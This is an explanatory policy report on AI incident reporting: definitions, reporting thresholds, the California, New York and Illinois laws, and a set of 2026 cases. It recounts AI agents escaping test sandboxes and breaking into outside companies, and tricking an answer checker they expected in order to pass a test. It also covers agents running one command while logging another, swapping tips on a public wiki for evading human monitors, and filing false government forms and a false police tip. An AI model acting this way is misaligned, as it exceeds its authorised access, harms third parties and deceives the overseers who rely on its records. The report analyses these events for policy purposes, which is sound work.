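# Mandatory reporting of AI incidents that cause no serious harm, and how to set the reporting threshold

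## What it means to report an AI incident

Legislators have to decide whether an AI developer must tell the government when its model does something dangerous but nobody is harmed. The laws now in force mostly don't require a report until someone has died or been injured, or until the losses are very large. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the event fell outside California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

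Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medicines have relied on incident reports for decades, but incident reporting is new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine older industries to identify the choices for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. The conference version (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists only four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for such AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since passed laws.

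### The parts of a reporting law

A simple reporting rule might require a developer whose model has injured someone to notify a state emergency office within fifteen days. The rule specifies who reports, to whom and how fast. It also has a trigger, the condition that makes a report due, which here is an injury caused by the model. The threshold is separate from the trigger and sets how bad the injury must be. A legislature can raise or lower it without changing the rest of the rule. The rule doesn't say what happens after the developer reports. The office might file the report and do nothing, pass it to other agencies, open an investigation or fine the company.

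Someone also has to decide what goes into the report. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a standard template that covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. How much of this a first report needs depends on whether it is meant to let an outsider work out the cause or only to flag an event that deserves a closer look. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on which purpose a first report should serve.

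Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the designer has to settle | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the reports are for | Learning from failures; holding companies accountable |
| Actors | Who submits reports and who receives them | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | What kind of harm is at stake | Safety, rights, security |
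| Level of risk materialisation | How close the event came to harm | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | What happens to those who stay silent | Voluntary, mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who learns the reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

This list omits the reporting deadline, which is one of the first things a company's lawyers will look for. The choices also affect each other. A system for learning needs candid reports, but companies tend to be less candid when they expect a fine. This is why, as Wei and Heim found, few systems serve both goals at once.

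Proposals for AI incident reporting often leave much of this open. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles on the subject against their framework, and three addressed all seven dimensions. Eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory. For incidents that hurt nobody, the dispute is mostly about the level of risk materialisation and enforcement, or how close to causing harm an event must come before a company has to report it.

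### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim rank the level of risk materialisation in four steps, which they based on the safety science literature. A single hypothetical case can pass through all four.

A company trains a model that is very good at finding security holes in server software and using them to break in. This ability is a *hazard*, a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. The company may learn of it through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. So far the model has affected nothing outside the company's own machines.

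The company then runs the model in a test environment that it believes is sealed, but an engineer has left open a network connection through which the model can reach a hospital's appointment server. The hazard is now in an environment where it could do damage, which makes this a *hazardous situation* (Wei and Heim usually write just "situation"). Nothing has happened yet, and quite possibly nobody knows that the connection exists.

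During a test run, the model sends the hospital's server an attack that fails only because the hospital's staff installed a security update the night before. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of some circumstance outside the system's control. Neither the developer nor the model did anything to prevent the harm.

If the staff had delayed the update, the attack would have worked and the model would have copied patients' names and phone numbers, which would have been a *harm event*.

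The first two rungs, hazards and hazardous situations, are states of affairs, which Wei and Heim group as "issues" and some other writers call flaws. The next two, near misses and harm events, are incidents because they happen at a particular time. Testers and auditors have to look for issues, whereas incidents leave traces, such as a blocked connection or a patient's complaint. A duty to report incidents therefore covers what a model did, and a duty to report issues would extend to things it can do but may never have done.

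### No agreed definition

Wei and Heim surveyed the field and found no consensus on what "incident" means. They do not present their own definition as ideal or as ready for use in a rule. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions still conflicted over whether to count an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The best-known alternative comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". Readers of both papers can easily confuse the terms. In the hospital case, the OECD would label the first three rungs hazards and only the last an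 incident, while Wei and Heim would label only the first a hazard.

Other definitions treat the case differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the OECD's definition with that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone and includes "near harm" as well as alleged harm. A similar repository, AIAAIC, counts an event only once it has become public, so a failed attack known only to the developer would not qualify. Several definitions in Wei and Heim's survey cover only deployed models, which would exclude the hospital case because the model was still being tested. One definition in the survey even includes events where AI brought a benefit.

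People who agree on a definition can still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose the hospital's technicians spend two days checking that the attack failed. The OECD counts financial harm as harm to property, so the cost of those two days may make this an incident under its definition. Or suppose the model tried the same attack on forty hospitals in one night. Sidhu and colleagues list both difficulties as unsolved: where a near miss becomes a realised incident, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many.

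Legislators have largely avoided defining "incident". The EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws instead define a narrower class of reportable event, called a "serious incident" in Europe and a "critical safety incident" in the two states. The wide sense of "incident", which includes near misses, is more useful for asking whether developers should report events that hurt nobody, because the narrow sense settles that question by definition.

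### Terms that are easy to confuse

A near miss causes no harm, whereas a low-harm incident may well cause some, but no physical injury or large financial loss. Suppose the model did get into the hospital's server and copied the phone numbers of 300 patients, and the hospital spent $20,000 on cleaning up. Nobody was injured and the sum is small, so this is a low-harm incident rather than a near miss: the hospital still lost money, and the model took patients' private data without their consent. Perset and Aranda's list of actual harms covers both harms, with financial loss under harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights law under a separate heading.

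Low-harm incidents include all near misses and many other incidents. A law that required reports only of serious injuries and near misses would not cover the leak of the 300 phone numbers, which did too much damage to be a near miss but too little to be serious.

"Low-harm" describes only an incident's outcome, not the harm it could have caused. An attack that a lucky update stopped could have been aimed at the system that dispenses a hospital's drugs. The OECD uses a separate label, "serious AI hazard", for events that could plausibly have led to a death or serious damage, whatever their actual outcome.

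A company that fails to report an incident may face civil or criminal penalties under a mandatory system, but faces no formal consequence under a voluntary one. The operator of a voluntary system may offer something in return for a report, such as technical help or access to what others have reported. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends that a country run both kinds of system, along with a third channel for reports from the public.

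Wei and Heim distinguish "reporting" from "disclosure", which writers on AI policy often use interchangeably, by who receives the information. A report goes from one party to one institution that has some responsibility for oversight, while a disclosure goes from one party to many, typically the public. They use "sharing" for exchanges in several directions, as when companies warn one another. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through records requests, and officials may know of an incident that the public never hears about. A company can also go to the public without any duty to report, and OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach was a disclosure.

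An incident also differs from a software vulnerability, which is a weakness that an outsider could exploit. The hospital's server software had a vulnerability from the day someone wrote the faulty code, and the incident occurred when the model tried to use it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that procedures for reporting security problems assume an attacker and treat the operator of the attacked system as the victim. In an AI safety incident, the AI system is the source of the harm and the people to protect are outside it. Wei and Heim avoid the word "vulnerability" for AI hazards for this reason. They add that the remedies differ too, because a programmer can often patch a security hole, while a model's bad behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove.

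AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and can operate other software, make it harder to separate security incidents from safety incidents. The break-in at the hospital is a security incident for the hospital and a safety incident for the developer, and the two organisations might have to report it to different authorities.

### Frontier developers and internal use

The newest reporting duties fall on frontier developers. In California and New York, these are companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a quantity that only the largest training runs reach. A hospital that uses such a model or a small firm that builds an app on it is not a frontier developer.

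These companies are also heavy users of their own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively inside the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system is not yet doing useful work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the task instead, and includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. For incident reporting, "internal use" should also cover training and testing, because a model can reach the outside world during those stages, as the one in the hospital case did.

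This use is extensive. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Models used inside a developer may also have fewer restraints than the public versions. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request. They can also give internal systems permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing experimental code and starting new training runs.

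Internal use matters to reporting mainly because outsiders see so little of it. When a public product misbehaves, users complain, researchers examine it and journalists write about it, so a regulator may hear of the problem even if the company stays silent. Kwon and Casper find no comparable signals from internal use, where information comes out only when the company chooses to release it. An incident that reaches a third party is a partial exception, since the victim may notice an intrusion, though without necessarily knowing its source. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

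## The AI incidents of 2026 that caused no injury and no large loss

The Hugging Face breach began during a routine test in which OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit security flaws, on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, and the other was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off some of the models' safeguards so that the scores would show their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, to contain the models.

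### From the test to the break-in

Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into one program through one specified flaw. On 8 July some agents got onto the internet, and others found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI server. Two days later an agent found 14 login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where the other agents could get them.

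The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents first ran commands in one Hugging Face server process, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several of the company's computing clusters. By the end they had run code in 41 of the processes that handle its datasets, copied some private data, taken credentials for internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, which never reached a released product.

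An intruder with that much access might have planted malicious software in the models and code that developers download from Hugging Face. The company checked and found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack run from end to end by a system of AI agents. The company had told law enforcement and did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

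On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, where agents in other test runs had taken over part of the research infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, so the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

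That first disclosure, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), initially called the stronger of the two models a "pre-release model". OpenAI corrected this a week later, explaining that it had never intended to release the model. The disclosure also left out two months of earlier trouble.

### The warning signs from May

On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the online files its task required, and it tried to reach the internet but failed. Within a week other agents were leaving notes for each other on an internal server. By 26 May some had got online, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. Other agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

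Clearer signs appeared a month later. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server they were using, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, tightened its controls and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from these new runs.

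OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. The worst known result before the break-in was a crashed server inside OpenAI, so the earlier events were near misses and low-harm incidents. The public did not hear about the May activity until OpenAI spoke at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August.

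### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at the company. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

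The attack grew partly out of a defect in the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which left many agents with a task they could not solve honestly. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had built no such check. By 10 July most messages on the board were about fooling the check they expected. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test solutions.

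The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they joined it anyway. Some also falsified their records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. METR saw only small trials of this technique but could not rule out that it had missed others. Falsified records matter for any reporting system because the developer's logs are often the best evidence of what a model did.

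OpenAI set the period the investigators would cover as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 to 13 July, which Fortune (2026) gave as the whole period. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. This scope excluded the warning signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

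METR describes at length the weaknesses of its investigation. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also write that some of their decisions about wording and redaction were affected by the risk that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, still comes largely from the company itself.

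### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents had been active on the open internet since May. They used DseWiki as a message board. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In more than 15,000 edits, the agents traded test answers and tips for evading OpenAI's restrictions and human monitors. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups. Fortune (2026) reported that these agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox. The researchers who found the agents doubt that OpenAI wanted them to write on the web.

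Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter made the story public on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Others said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged any investigation of the incident.

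OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after the Reuters story, and did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident. The company considered the behaviour similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. It had sent the European Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not tell Nolan and other journalists when the report arrived.

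The known harm is slight, limited to thousands of unwanted edits and a moderator's lost time. Some posts also discussed how to attack the wiki with malicious scripts and impersonate its moderators, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputes this.

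The first accounts also understated how far the activity had spread, describing six to eight weeks of posts on one site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding other sites. Fortune reported 12 more, with activity both before and after the period the Nightingale researchers first described.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models

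After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic had given the models fictional targets, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. One model broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations knew about any of them until the review.

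Anthropic has since raised the count to four. In August, while assembling material for an investigation by METR, it found a batch of transcripts that the first review had missed. SecurityWeek reported that the batch showed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September, about eight months after it happened, and said that further analysis had found no other case as severe.

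On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty sandbox did not cause the incident.

Much less is known about Meta's case. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, lists Meta with Anthropic among the companies whose AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems, and adds that California's reporting law did not cover these incidents. The article does not say when Meta's incident happened, what harm it caused or how Meta discovered it.

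### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's next disclosure, in October, concerned a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A State Department official said the department had received one application in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of these incomplete applications, and the model did not compromise its systems. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October.

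In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed this in late September too and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they could have lost time on it or pursued an innocent person.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the October cases into four types. Models submitted forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request. The White House called the use of government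 systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and demanded that AI companies report such incidents immediately.

### How outsiders found out

The delays below run from the first known event until somebody outside the developer knew that its model was responsible.

| Incident | Actual harm | Plausible harm | Earlier warning signs | Delay | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Private data, code and credentials taken | Malicious software in widely used downloads | Several from May, including alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 9 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
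| German wiki | Unwanted edits, moderator's time | Attacks on the site and its users | Agents were using message boards inside OpenAI in May | Over 3 months | Independent researchers and Reuters |
| Four break-ins by Claude models | Unauthorised access; several hundred rows of data taken in one case | Larger thefts of data or disruption | None disclosed | Over 3 months for the first three disclosed, counted from the earliest; about 8 for the fourth | Anthropic |
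| Visa applications | 20 false submissions | False government records | The first application, in May | About 5 months | Anthropic and US officials |
| Philadelphia police tip | One false tip | A misdirected murder inquiry | None disclosed | Over 2 months | Anthropic and the police |

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have detected an intrusion while it was under way. The wiki's moderator saw the unwanted pages and deleted them. The State Department and the Philadelphia police received the false submissions through channels that anyone can use. Public knowledge of the incidents therefore depended mostly on a developer searching its own records and deciding to publish what it found.

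A search by one company can also prompt another. After OpenAI disclosed its findings, Anthropic reviewed its old tests and found break-ins that nobody had noticed for months. The list of known incidents therefore depends partly on who has looked, and it is weak evidence of how often models behave this way or which developer's models do it most.

Members of Congress have tried to get a fuller count. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complains that Anthropic did not say how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment, or whether it had told any government body. After the Hugging Face breach, Casar and Rep. Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI's agents had already been posting on the German wiki when the company, according to Ryan, refused to answer.

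## What California, New York and Illinois require to be reported

State law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to any official. Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents: California with SB 53 in September 2025, New York with the RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Only California's was in force when the breach happened. The other two would have raised the same doubts, because all three define a critical safety incident identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied that definition to the breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

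### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California act lists four kinds of event (full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Kind of event | What has to happen | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
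| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service copied all of a company's weights, the company would still have nothing to report under this heading unless someone was hurt.

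A catastrophe must be large and must happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or it acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. Harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

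The act sets a much lower threshold for loss of control, since a single bodily injury is enough and it need not be serious. A developer would have to report an incident in which an escaped model moved a laboratory robot and broke a technician's finger, but not one in which the same model spent a week inside another company's servers and hurt nobody.

Only the deception category can therefore cover a low-harm incident. It applies when the answer to each of these questions is yes:

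- Did the model use deceptive techniques?
- Did it use them against its own developer, as opposed to a customer or a stranger?
- Did it do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring?
- Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour?
- Did the way it happened demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?

The act does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", so the developer has to interpret both terms before it knows whether a report is due.

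### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

The tampering and loss-of-control categories do not cover this incident because both require an injury, and nobody was injured. Most people would still call it a loss of control, since OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed.

The agents' conduct in the breach was of a kind the catastrophe category covers. They carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the financial damage was limited, and nothing suggests that it came near $1 billion.

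The five answers are less certain about deception. Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had studied the agents' records. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. In August, METR investigated and found that some agents had falsified their own records, which made it hard to argue that there had been no deception at all.

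It is less clear that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls. They got out of the sandbox through an unknown software flaw, which defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. They aimed much of their deception at an automated check on their answers that OpenAI had never built. The company could argue that a model cannot subvert monitoring that doesn't exist. The state could reply that the logs are a form of monitoring, because staff use them to find out what a model did, and that the agents had corrupted some of them.

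The evaluation exemption applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, so it probably does not help OpenAI. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, was not designed to find out whether a model would deceive its developer or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the behaviour arguably occurred outside the kind of evaluation the law exempts. Mission Local described the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, without mentioning that the exemption depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit.

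Arnold and Llerena find the condition on catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities make a catastrophe somewhat more likely, and that a break-in with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. There is a reasonable case that the incident did meet the condition, because unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control are two of the act's three routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. They might also have been able to use their access to plant malicious code in widely downloaded files. However, they planted none in anything that Hugging Face released, and they were mainly seeking information about their own test.

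The word "increased" is also hard to apply because the act gives no baseline. Suppose a model has been capable of an attack for months before an incident reveals this. The developer could say that it has only learned of the risk and that the risk itself has not increased. Officials could answer that the incident shows the risk is higher than anyone had assumed.

In July, a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI that it had nothing to report. By September, METR's findings could have supported the opposite advice, although the case would still have been weakest on the catastrophic risk condition. The developer alone makes the initial judgement. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need reports to learn whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, yet the law requires no report until the developer has established both.

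### The state's position

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed with OpenAI on this question. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, testified to the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

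That is a fair description of the law, but it does not settle this case. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident at an AI company, criminals break in and steal something. Here the company's own models broke in, which is much closer to what the deception and loss-of-control categories are about. Neither statement identifies the condition the breach failed to meet. Snow also testified 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records.

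Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and a court, not the office, would then decide what the definition means. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the thresholds for an incident report when the Legislature passed the law. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

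### Deadlines, contents and penalties

New York's act follows California's closely, differing mainly in the deadline and the penalties (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
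| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

Illinois shares the other two states' scope, definitions and core obligations, according to Dunne (2026), in a commentary for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. It also requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, which no other state does. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and the audits begin a year later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

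California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies can argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York's deadline can start running earlier, once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable in both states, and both deadlines had started running on 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face, the reports would have been due on 4 August in California and 23 July in New York. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either date.

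A report would have contained little. Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The last item confirms that the duty extends to models the public cannot use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report could leave out, including how strong the sandbox was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents. OpenAI could have complied without mentioning the warning signs it had seen since May.

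New York may be able to ask for more, since its act has a section on rulemaking authority. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make only regulations that accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's own.

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For them, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and New York's higher maximum for repeat violations is also small relative to revenue. The law may still matter to these companies for other reasons, such as the publicity of a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

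Members of the public can also file reports with the Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face or the moderator of the German wiki could have done so. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

### A separate channel for internal use

SB 53 also requires some reporting on internal use when there has been no incident. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has the same rule, except that developers need its office's agreement to use a different schedule.

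An event like the Hugging Face breach could appear in one of these summaries, but it doesn't have to, because the act does not list what an assessment must cover. A developer could describe its general approach to the risk that models will evade oversight and leave out a case in which they did. The information could also be months old when it arrived. Arnold and Llerena warn of a perverse incentive in such rules. A company that must hand over the results of its risk assessments but can decide how thorough they are may do fewer of them or do them less carefully.

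The summaries are confidential in both California and New York, and only officials who need the information may see them. New York's office may pass them to other parts of government. California's act lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the summaries are not among the documents it lists. Arnold and Llerena regard such limits as a mistake because the federal government, which is usually better placed than a state to deal with threats to national security, may never see the information.

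### How many reports have been filed

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries through an online portal. Its page linking to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of either. The first official figures should appear in the annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed.

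Those figures will be hard to interpret. If the count is zero, there may have been no serious failures, or developers may have read the definition as narrowly as the office did in August. The incidents of 2026 make the second explanation more likely. Mission Local lists break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models and the German wiki episode as events that SB 53 did not cover, so the count could be zero even in a year with several serious failures.

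### How California raised its threshold

The Legislature had already passed a bill with a lower threshold. This was SB 1047, by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The text in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. The term meant an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The increase had to come about in one of four ways:

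- a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked or gained unauthorised access to its weights, or the weights escaped;
- a technical or administrative control failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

None of the first three requires anyone to be hurt. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and he has a good case, since the agents acted on their own and the sandbox failed. SB 1047 would not have required deception, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, a condition similar to the hardest one to meet in SB 53's deception category.

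In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and lacked a basis in evidence about how AI was developing. These objections had little to do with incident reporting. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened a working group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The group cited as precedent other fields in which governments collect reports of near misses as well as actual harm.

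Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and his first version of the reporting duty was fairly broad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes that version and the amendments Wiener had agreed to. Under the first version, developers would have had to report unauthorised access to weights whether or not it hurt anyone. They would also have had to report loss of control if it damaged property, and any case of a model deceiving them outside a test for deception, whether or not it raised catastrophic risk. One of the agreed amendments would also have required developers to report when a model first reached a danger threshold they had set themselves.

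The table compares how the three California texts treat events in which nobody is hurt.

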